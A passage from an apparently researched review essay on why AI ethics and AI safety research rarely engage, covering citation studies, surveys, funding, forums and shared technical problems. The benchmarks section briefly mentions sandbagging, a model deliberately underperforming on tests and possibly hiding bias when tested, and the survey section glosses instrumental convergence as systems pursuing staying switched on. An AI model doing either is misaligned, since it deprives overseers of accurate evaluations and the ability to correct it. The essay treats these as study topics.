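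The overall picture also holds under a pessimistic assumption about errors. The 100 disengaged papers they checked came from about 3,364. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly, a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, the model would have missed another 100 papers that engage with the other field, raising the share from 4.6% to about 7.4%. Most papers would still not discuss the other field's positions, but the counts of 72, 59 and 32 could be fairly inaccurate. The agreement figures cover only the two scores, so there is no reported check of the 75% and 60%.

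### Silence without a snub

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields. Their scores can show that a paper doesn't discuss something, but not that its writer refused to, and many papers have no reason to. For example, about a fifth of the disengaged papers study robustness, meaning how to keep a system working when its inputs are unusual or hostile, and 12% deal with noisy data. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones dealt with robustness. In 27 cases, the risk discussed in a safety paper was a poor choice of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training begins.

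The 95.4% also needs a comparison, because most papers in any field solve a problem and rarely discuss what the neighbouring field believes. The same language model could be used to measure how often robotics papers address the positions of language-processing researchers, or how often FAccT papers address those of human–computer interaction researchers. If about 95% of those papers were also disengaged, the figure would not be evidence that AI ethics and AI safety are unusual. It would also help to leave out papers on subjects like noisy data and calculate the share among papers on values or regulation, where the other field's view plainly matters.

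Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because these usually lack the metadata they needed, but safety researchers do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong. The count of six confrontational safety papers may therefore understate how often safety researchers criticise AI ethics. Their sample also lacks ethics research from law and philosophy journals.

The abstracts in the two collections have grown more alike, mainly because safety abstracts have moved towards the average ethics abstract. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. If the convergence is real, it is perhaps because the fields increasingly work on the same problems (see "Technical problems both fields study"), even though they rarely discuss each other explicitly.

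### Harm to people in safety abstracts

Silva and Oduro studied the same question by comparing vocabulary. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Only 8.8% of the safety abstracts use the vocabulary of ethics, and 11.3% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts.

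These shares are far below the 40% of safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection that refer to ethics somewhere in their full text. The collections differ, but one likely reason is that safety researchers mention ethics in their introductions or literature reviews and leave it out of their abstracts.

Silva and Oduro argue more broadly that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. These counts are low partly because Silva and Oduro classified research on social bias in language models as ethics unless its main concern was the safety of highly capable systems. They acknowledge this problem, so they also examined how all 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm, regardless of assigned field, and found that three use the language of safety.

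Some of the papers they found concern safety measures. Researchers showed that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align a model, can harm speakers of African American English, and presented this work as ethics. People who build such filters need to know about it but could easily miss it if they read only safety papers.

In Silva and Oduro's collection, safety research is slightly more common at the three ethics conferences than the size of those conferences would predict. They published 2.5% of all the papers and 2.9% of the safety papers, or 63 papers. The other 97.1% of safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, but this is not strong evidence of separation because the ethics conferences are so small. Ethics research, by contrast, is unevenly spread, with about 34% of it at the same three conferences. Percentages like these need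 to be compared with a baseline, as do homophily and citations.

### A ratio for citations

A cross-citation ratio is the share of one field's references that go to the other field, divided by the share expected from the other field's size. In an invented example, safety papers contain 1,000 references to research in either field, 80 of them to ethics papers, and ethics papers make up half of the pool that safety researchers could have cited. The observed share is 8%, the expected share is 50%, and the ratio is 0.08/0.50 = 0.16. A ratio of 1 would mean that safety researchers cite ethics as often as its size predicts. References from ethics to safety have a separate ratio.

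No published study appears to have calculated either ratio for these two fields. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked a yes-or-no question, which doesn't provide either ratio. If every safety paper had 50 references and 40% of the papers cited exactly one ethics paper, ethics would receive 0.8% of all the references. Its share would be much larger if those same papers each cited many ethics papers.

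The hard part is deciding how many citations to expect between the fields. A paper from 2019 can't cite one from 2023, so the pool of citable papers has to change from year to year. A few famous papers also attract a large share of all citations. The most important factor here is that people mostly cite work on their own subject.

*Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) shows one way to handle this. It compares the real citations in computer science with three randomised versions that keep the number of references in each paper the same. The first draws the references at random. The second preserves the tendency to cite papers on similar topics, from the same country and from venues of similar rank. The third also preserves this tendency and comes closest to the real distribution of citations between famous and obscure papers.

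In the invented example, drawing at random from the pool would give 500 references to ethics, so the ratio is 80/500, or 0.16. Suppose that drawing from papers on similar topics would give 100. The ratio would then be 80/100, or 0.8. The first ratio would show that safety researchers rarely cite ethics, and the second would show that this is mainly because they work on other subjects. Only a low second ratio would be evidence that they overlook relevant work.

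The second ratio also has a weakness. If the topics are so narrow that each belongs almost entirely to one field, the expected number of citations between the fields will be close to zero, and even severe neglect will look normal. The topics need to be broad enough for both fields to work on them, as interpretability is.

*Homophily and missing links in citation networks* (2015) shows that physics papers are more likely to cite each other the more similar they are, and identifies pairs of closely related papers with no citation between them. With a similar list for AI ethics and AI safety, someone could read each pair and judge whether the missing citation mattered.

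Much of the necessary data is public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released the papers they labelled, as have Roytburg and Miller. The remaining work is to match these papers to a citation database and choose a sensible baseline.

### Maps of citations

Existing citation research doesn't measure how often AI ethics and AI safety cite each other. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) maps citations at the ethics conference and identifies one community around fairness and machine learning, another around explainability, and a large catch-all community around social science, ethics and accountability. It covers only FAccT's own papers, so it can't show how often they draw on AI safety.

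The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has mapped a much larger literature by using citations to group papers into clusters. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the map for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback. They found eight relevant clusters containing 15,197 papers in total.

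They also found a ninth cluster, of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI. Its most-cited works include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems* turned AI safety into a technical programme, yet it is grouped with books about superintelligence, apart from thousands of technical papers on robustness. The largest robustness cluster formed around two earlier papers, from 2014 and 2015, about images altered slightly to fool a classifier. So AI safety research is also divided into separate citation clusters.

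Unlike Toner and Acharya, Toney and Probasco (2023) searched for fairness research in *Who Cares About Trust?*. They took 13 terms, including "fairness", "bias" and "safety", from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and picked out 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of these terms. Algorithmic fairness and gender bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words) each have their own cluster, separate from the main clusters on explainability and on attacks that fool AI systems.

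The separation between these clusters may not reflect the divide between ethics and safety, because the map splits research very finely, into more than 120,000 clusters. Attempts to fool iris scanners and attempts to fool face recognition are in different clusters, though nobody thinks those researchers are in dispute. The two ethics clusters are also separate from each other.

Toney and Probasco also plotted citations between the 18 clusters and suggest that the clusters are strongly connected. They drew a line between two clusters if there were at least five citations between them in one year, which is a low threshold for clusters that can contain thousands of papers. Their plot confirms that ideas move between clusters. But they did not calculate how many citations to expect, so the plot does not show whether fairness and robustness researchers cite each other more or less than that.

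Later figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which is part of CSET. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Toner and Acharya had estimated less than 1%. ETO says it had to write its own definition of AI safety because there was "no authoritative Journal of AI Safety to consult". Its definition is broad, and it lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its notable clusters of AI safety research, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would recommend. As a result, nobody can use these totals to compare ethics with safety.

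The current map is also less useful for studying citations than the old one. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the clusters now depend on text similarity as well as citations, so two papers can share a cluster because they use the same words, even if neither research group has heard of the other.

### What researchers have read

Finding out what AI ethics and AI safety researchers have read usually means asking them, but the most relevant survey asked a different group. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts from AI safety and machine learning.

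| Concept | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but the results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and about another 16% knew a little about it.

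The last two rows of the table cover Markov random fields and empirical risk minimization, which are standard topics in machine learning, yet over 40% of these experts barely knew them. Not knowing a technical term from AI safety is therefore only weak evidence of ignoring the field, since people also forget or never learn much of their own field. Familiarity with safety concepts has probably also risen since the survey, because the big conferences now publish much more safety research.

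Field found that people who knew less about safety concepts tended to worry less, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave respondents short passages to read, some of which argued for taking AI risk seriously, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the theory that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

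The survey's main limitation for studying the divide between ethics and safety is who took part. Field sorted respondents into academics, people in industry, safety researchers and others, with no category for ethics researchers, so the survey can't show whether someone who publishes at FAccT has read about scalable oversight. Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers about ethics work either, such as whether they know that several common definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once.

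*Studying People to Study AI* surveyed both fields, with 93 responses and 17 interviews. Technical researchers reported working across disciplines less often than researchers in social science, governance and philosophy, and they placed less value on research with human subjects. The questions were about methods and collaboration, not what people read or cite. Most respondents came through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, so researchers who ignore the other field were less likely to be asked.

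## What keeps the communities apart

AI safety has its own forums, career advisers, funders and employers, so people can train for it and spend years in it without needing to work with anyone in AI ethics. Several studies document these institutions, but it is less clear how much each one contributes to the divide, because hardly anyone has compared researchers who passed through them with researchers who didn't. Most of the evidence also concerns AI safety, since few people have studied AI ethics as a community.

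### How people enter AI safety

In 2024 the journal *First Monday* published a study of AI safety by Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good.

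Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's epistemic culture, meaning how its members form, test and pass on beliefs. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

They begin their argument with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and decides on a career in reducing risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Nothing along this route leads her to read about biased lending algorithms, although no one discourages her from doing so.

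Forecasting gives safety researchers a shared set of questions. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and asked each when human-level AI would arrive and how likely an existential catastrophe was. A researcher who studies how a bank treats applicants today has little use for either estimate. Prize competitions probably have a similar effect, because newcomers work on the problem the sponsor chooses.

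Personal acquaintance also matters. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the independent researcher Alex Altair explains that he needs to vet strangers who apply to join his team, but not people he already knows. Relying on acquaintance saves time for a small group in a hurry, but it favours people already in the AI safety community.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their study, so it has no comparison group. Many academic fields also have online discussions, prizes, and mentors who hire people they know. Finding out whether AI safety is unusually closed would require studying AI ethics in the same way.

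Eight of the insiders McLean interviewed considered AI safety too insular. Two of them said safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, on the grounds that extinction matters infinitely more than racism or the concentration of power. Two others blamed jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that some people wanted to work only with people who shared their views.

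These counts are minimums because McLean did not raise every topic in every interview. He also chose people partly for their diverse opinions, and all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The interviews are good evidence that insiders make this criticism, but not of how many agree with it.

Even a shared vocabulary may not bring the communities much closer. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes "safety" as a boundary object, a term loose enough for different groups to use together without agreeing on what it means. A term like this makes it easier to start cooperating, but the groups can also come away with different ideas of what they agreed to.

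### Forums instead of conferences

AI ethics researchers publish at the FAccT and AIES conferences, while AI safety researchers post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in the rationalist movement, and the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. Safety researchers also publish at the big machine learning conferences, but some of their work appears first or only on the forums.

In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and didn't want to. The first reason bears most directly on the divide, because researchers who believe they already know their whole audience have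 no reason to write for people they don't know, including almost everyone in AI ethics.

Another reason is the slow pace of academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Expecting human-level AI soon can therefore change where people publish and who reads their work.

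The forums are more distinctive than preprints, which can't explain the separation alone because machine learning researchers of every kind post them. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work to LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A fairness researcher with a long list of FAccT papers would therefore have to start as a newcomer.

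The forums also affect how outsiders see the field. LessWrong has hosted posts on transhumanism and eugenics alongside technical work, and Krueger wrote that some claims popular there lead established academics to see its users as confident and ignorant. Two of McLean's interviewees wanted more contact with universities. They accepted that forums spread results quickly, but thought weaker review lowered the average quality.

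In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He also found that nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. Navaie had no comparison group, so the result doesn't show that alignment research is checked less than other fields. The count would probably be close to zero in most fields, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself.

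The difference in publishing habits is well documented, as are the reasons safety researchers give for it. These habits plausibly reduce contact with AI ethics, but this is untested. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection would allow a simple test. If forums and websites keep the fields apart, its peer-reviewed safety papers should discuss ethics more often than those from laboratories' websites, even when topic and year are the same.

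### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". The figure comes from an article in Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder but still criticises how much the field depends on a small circle of donors. These donors also support much of the field's training, including MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years.

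*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) puts the same foundation's grants for safety-focused AI research at more than $270 million from 2016 to 2023, or about $34 million a year. The later total covers roughly two years, so annual funding appears to have about tripled, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of grant.

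The foundation's early decisions help explain why AI safety developed apart from existing academic fields. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed with many of its controversial views, but admitted he knew little about AI research and noticed that few people better placed to judge endorsed the organisation.

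By 2016 he had changed his mind about whose endorsement counted. He wrote that no field, academic or otherwise, could claim to be the source of expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the institute's staff. If no field has the relevant expertise, a funder has to create it, and an applicant's standing in computer science or AI ethics matters less.

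Taillandier and colleagues draw on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential-risk research and transhumanism, and on 15 later interviews about AI safety. They argue that effective altruists challenge the authority of academic experts while also trying to remake academic fields from within. Open Philanthropy's money drew people out of universities, but it also funded a centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and replaced support that was missing elsewhere. One computer science professor told them that if he worked on AI safety he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students.

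AI safety is no longer a field with a single donor, however. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The same analysis finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, a heavily researched topic. Companies presumably pay for most of that research through salaries, which a count of grants misses.

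Comparable funding totals for AI ethics are hard to find. Universities pay for much of the work through salaries and scholarships, so counting grants would understate the total. Acknowledgements in papers identify some other funders. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported Strauss and colleagues' critical study of corporate research, discussed below. A Canadian public scholarship supported the lead researcher of *Studying People to Study AI*.

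One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* felt that a conference meant for both fields still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". This is one person's impression, but it fits how some funders describe what they want. The study points to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which both mainly sought technical work. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on donors concerned with extreme risks from AI, also describes their efforts as unusually focused on technical rather than social problems. Another expert interviewed for the study, who reviews grant applications, had seen some movement towards including social research.

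Unequal funding would explain why one field grew faster, but not why the two rarely work together, since a donor could pay for joint projects. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX could help test whether donors keep the fields apart, though nobody appears to have used it this way. FTX's Future Fund backed many AI safety projects in 2022 and dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt that year. If donors do keep the fields apart, researchers who lost this funding should have become more likely to collaborate outside AI safety than similar researchers who kept theirs.

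### What companies publish

Companies employ many safety researchers and publish little on ethics. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that research on ethics and bias now receives attention only from academics.

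"Only" is probably too strong. The charts omit the number where an institution has fewer than ten papers in a category, so a company could have published several papers on bias without a visible count. Each paper also gets a single label, so one that uses alignment training to reduce bias could easily be counted under alignment. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality. Their search terms, such as "language model" and "GPT", would also miss much of the research on face recognition or credit scoring, where fairness research has a longer history. Elsewhere they make the safer claim that ethics research is far more prominent at universities.

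Company papers on generative AI are cited more often than university papers. After dividing credit among co-authors, Strauss and colleagues count about 1,500 company papers with an average of 78 citations each, and about 3,600 university papers with an average of 22. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities in the study. A newcomer who starts with the most-cited papers will therefore read a lot about alignment and little about discrimination.

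The reason companies publish so little on ethics is less certain. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, but they did not test either explanation. The commercial explanation has some support from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. But such screening would discourage embarrassing safety research just as much as embarrassing research on bias, so it can't by itself explain why companies prefer one to the other.

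Companies are also less unusual than they seem in neglecting harm in everyday use. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, which made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. If profit were the main reason for the neglect, the gap would probably be larger.

It is also unclear whether working at a company isolates people. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by companies and universities. *What holds AI safety together?* maps 363 institutions in AI safety and reaches a different conclusion. The network scored 0.087 on a scale where 0 means institutions mix at random and 1 means they work only with their own kind. The paper calls AI safety a "trading zone", in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while remaining independent.

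Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more papers in that network than any other institution but were much less central than the leading universities. Because the students relied on famous papers, their map may over-represent collaborations between well-known institutions. Still, it suggests that academics and company researchers work together within AI safety, and that the field's separation from AI ethics needs some further explanation.

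### Methods and mentors

Differences in training may help keep the communities apart. AI ethics has a stronger tradition of interviews, fieldwork and other research with people, whereas much AI safety research consists of experiments on models. For *Studying People to Study AI*, 93 experts rated how much various factors had kept them from doing research with human subjects, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4.

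| Barrier | Technical researchers | Sociotechnical researchers | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |

Lack of time was the biggest barrier overall, at 2.6. Time, money and access to participants held back every group, with no significant difference between disciplines. But technical researchers were less sure of the methods than other researchers and more inclined to use existing data.

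Cost gives researchers another reason to choose computational work over studies of people. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another designed a $300,000 study of how people work with AI but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Students also have a good reason to choose a benchmark they can finish in a few months over a study that requires a year of recruiting participants.

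Supervisors also influence what researchers study, particularly early in their careers. One doctoral student interested in social questions said their adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores and reaching AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" work that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided studies with human subjects because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Such pressures can pass a preference for technical methods from one generation of researchers to the next, but the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in human research than most.

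The survey also gives some reason to doubt that differences in belief explain the divide. When respondents rated the risk and imminence of four scenarios, including biased decisions and human extinction, the disciplines largely agreed on how serious these were. The only significant difference was that governance researchers considered the scenarios more imminent. Asked what would be most useful, technical and sociotechnical researchers both leaned towards human methods, though the margin among technical researchers was only a little over half as large. One philosopher in the study said the methods were different but "the mental structure" was the same, and complained that it was hard to find the right people to talk to.

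Most of the survey's respondents came from a joint conference, which people with irreconcilable views probably avoid. A respondent's discipline also doesn't determine whether they belong to the ethics or the safety community. A technical researcher may work on fairness, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. The survey is therefore evidence that unfamiliar methods and missing contacts are barriers among people who are willing to cooperate, but it doesn't measure how many are unwilling.

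### The cost of criticism

Depending on a few donors could also discourage safety researchers from taking up ethics researchers' arguments. The best-known complaint about this came at the end of 2021 from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk themselves. They had written a paper arguing that their field lacked a rigorous method and relied too heavily on one set of assumptions about the future.

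Cremer wrote that her paper with Kemp went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that the two lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication because they feared that criticising central figures would lead people to lose funding from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. She also said that many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them, and that some people thanked the pair privately but did not want to be named.

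The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry to hear this and offered to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. Others doubted that Open Philanthropy had the agenda people attributed to it, or argued that a funder is entitled to refuse weak research. But a funder may judge research weak partly because it dislikes the conclusion. Open Philanthropy has said that it turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, for many reasons, so a rejected critic can't easily know which one applied.

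Sceptics also asked for examples of criticism that fear had suppressed. Defenders of the complaint answered that there would be few, because people who are afraid do not publish. That is a fair point, but it means published work can't settle the question. Researchers could anonymously survey grant recipients about what they had decided not to write, and why.

Several of McLean's interviewees attacked their own field by name, on the website of a safety organisation. Adam Gleave, who founded that organisation, said the safety community had quite possibly been harmful for the world. Well-established people risk less by talking this way than a student applying for a first grant, so we can infer little from their openness about how free junior researchers feel. Cremer's account is credible evidence that two researchers suffered for dissenting, but nobody has documented that fear of funders keeps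 safety researchers away from AI ethics.

### The missing study of AI ethics

Both communities may contribute to the divide, but no study has examined AI ethics the way Ahmed and colleagues examined AI safety. A citation map like the one in *Four Years of FAccT* can't show how people enter the field, who pays them or what happens to those who disagree with their colleagues. It is therefore easy to blame the divide on AI safety's forums and donors just because researchers have studied them.

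Ethics researchers also seem to keep their distance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for example, found a larger share of confrontational papers on the ethics side. One sociotechnical researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* thought that social scientists and specialists in human–computer interaction should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation. A technical researcher in the same study suspected the safety community of some prejudice, because it believes that much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia. Many ethics researchers work at universities and may well have noticed this attitude.

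## Technical problems both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers by the risks they discuss and the remedies they propose, and found that AI ethics and AI safety overlap in several areas, including how to learn what people value and how to audit a system. This overlap doesn't by itself show that anyone is wasting effort, because two fields can study the same thing to answer different questions, and sometimes they use the same word for different things.

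### Sorting risks and remedies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up separate lists of risks and mitigation strategies for AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics risks fall into six broad categories, such as discrimination and misinformation, which are divided into 60 narrow ones. The safety risks fall into eight broad categories (they write "seven" but list eight), such as adversarial attacks and unsafe exploration, with 56 narrow ones. The mitigation strategies fall into 79 narrow categories for ethics and 70 for safety. One of the two researchers then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three narrow risk categories and up to three narrow mitigation categories.

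The lists differ a great deal. Nearly half the ethics papers (843) discuss bias in automated decisions, the most common risk in that collection. The most common risk in the safety papers is a poor choice of model, which 282 of them discuss. Few safety papers discuss recourse (what a person can do to change an automated decision) or designing systems together with the people they affect, and few ethics papers discuss collusion between AI agents or mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system develops a goal of its own.

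The researcher also labelled every paper using the two lists combined. Among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories given to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those given to safety papers came from the ethics list. So researchers work on the other field's problems without discussing the other field. But the combined list contains near-duplicates, such as two entries for jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules), one from each field's list, so a paper on jailbreaking could be labelled with either. Nobody checked the labels independently.

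Some of the overlap is only verbal, because a keyword search would count different meanings of the same word as one topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one paper in which "alignment" refers to the directions of gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model, and another in which it refers to agreement between a model's decisions and people's. *SoK*, a 2023 survey by the security researchers Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, uses "bias" both for the error of a model too simple to fit its data and for the source of discrimination against a group.

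### Five overlaps

The table pairs some of the closest categories from the two lists of remedies and, for benchmarks, the two lists of risks.

| Problem | Ethics category | Papers | Safety category | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | Eliciting preferences or values | 114 | Reward modelling and inferring values from behaviour | 122 |
| Benchmarks | Unreliable benchmarks | 46 | Inflated benchmarks and failed reproductions | 123 |
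| Data shift | Fairness under distribution shift | 78 | Generalising to unfamiliar data | 217 |
| Auditing | Internal and external audits | 153 | Risk assessments and audits | 150 |
| Unlearning | Machine unlearning | 1 | Unlearning unsafe information or behaviour | 20 |

Safety researchers mostly study how AI systems can learn human values. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. Ethics researchers focus more on whom developers ask and what happens when those people disagree. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a moral question, and 70 of 100 raters prefer the first while 30 prefer the second. A reward model that gives each answer a single score will rank the majority's answer higher, and a chatbot trained to maximise the score may give that answer to everyone.

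Safety researchers know about this problem, and 24 of their papers cover learning from several stakeholders. Ethics researchers have done far more work on participation, with 290 papers on design led by affected communities. Safety researchers could borrow their procedures for choosing and consulting people. Ethics researchers could use reward modelling to train a system to follow the result of a consultation, and test whether it does. Huang and colleagues (2024), whose work Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, partly did this by using a public deliberation to help decide how a language model should behave.

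The agreement is closest on benchmarks. Among the 163 papers that are not disengaged, about three quarters from each field discuss what should count as evidence that a system is safe. Researchers in both fields question validity, which for a benchmark means that a higher score reflects more of what it is supposed to measure. In ethics, Eriksson and colleagues object that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a tool meant to detect whether a language model treats a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a negation.

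Ethics researchers want test scores to predict whether outcomes will be fair, while safety researchers want them to predict whether a system will fail or someone will misuse it. Thirteen safety papers study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Designers of fairness benchmarks could use this work, because a model that recognises it is being tested could also hide bias. Safety researchers could use ethics research on how people respond to AI systems, because testing what a model writes does not measure how the text affects readers.

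Data shift means that the data a system meets in use differ from the data it learned from. Safety researchers worry that the system will become less accurate, and ethics researchers that it will become less fair. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, showed how similar the mathematics is. Researchers who study generalisation divide data into "environments", such as different hospitals, and fairness researchers divide data into groups, such as women and men. One approach to generalisation looks for a representation of the input, Φ(x), that satisfies

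E[y | Φ(x), e₁] = E[y | Φ(x), e₂].

Here y is the outcome and e₁ and e₂ are two environments. The equation means that inputs with the same representation have the same average outcome in both environments. If e₁ and e₂ are social groups instead, this condition is close to a fairness criterion called group sufficiency. Creager and colleagues list several more such parallels.

Creager and colleagues also adapted a method from fairness research to find environments that nobody had labelled. Some fairness researchers use the method when the data do not identify the groups they want to protect. They search for a division of the data on which the model does badly. Creager and colleagues tested their version on pictures of birds. Most of the training pictures showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so an ordinary classifier learned to rely on the background. It was 97.3% accurate on average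 but only 60.3% accurate on its worst group. The adapted method raised worst-group accuracy to 78.7% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. A method that was given the group labels reached 84.6% on the worst group.

The borrowed method works only if the initial model has learned the misleading feature. It failed in a test with coloured digits when the initial model had learned the digits' shapes instead.

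Other researchers noticed the connection. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarised an earlier version of the work for ethics readers, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) examined the link in medical data. In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) designed one method for both purposes but tested it only on synthetic data and handwritten digits. The ethics report also points out a difference between the goals. The choice of which fairness criterion to enforce depends on the context and on one's view of the world, so more data can't settle it.

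Audits are about equally common in the two collections. Ethics audits often check systems already in use for unequal treatment. Ethics researchers also developed model cards, short standard descriptions of a model and its limits. Safety assessments focus more on what a system might do. Some are safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Each list has a category the other lacks. The safety list has 39 papers on capability thresholds and other limits that developers fix in advance. An ethics auditor could likewise state beforehand at what level of disparity a system would be withdrawn. The ethics list has 72 papers on redress and liability, which safety researchers will need if an assessment is wrong and someone is hurt.

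Data governance covers where training data come from and what developers may do with them. Ethics papers concentrate on consent, copyright and documentation, while safety papers focus more on what a model memorises and how its data affect its abilities. Researchers in both fields discuss machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, but they may need different things from it. A woman who asks a company to delete her medical record gets what she wants if the record no longer influences the model. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon must also prevent it from deriving the answer from the rest of its training data, so a method that satisfies the woman's request could still fail for the developer.

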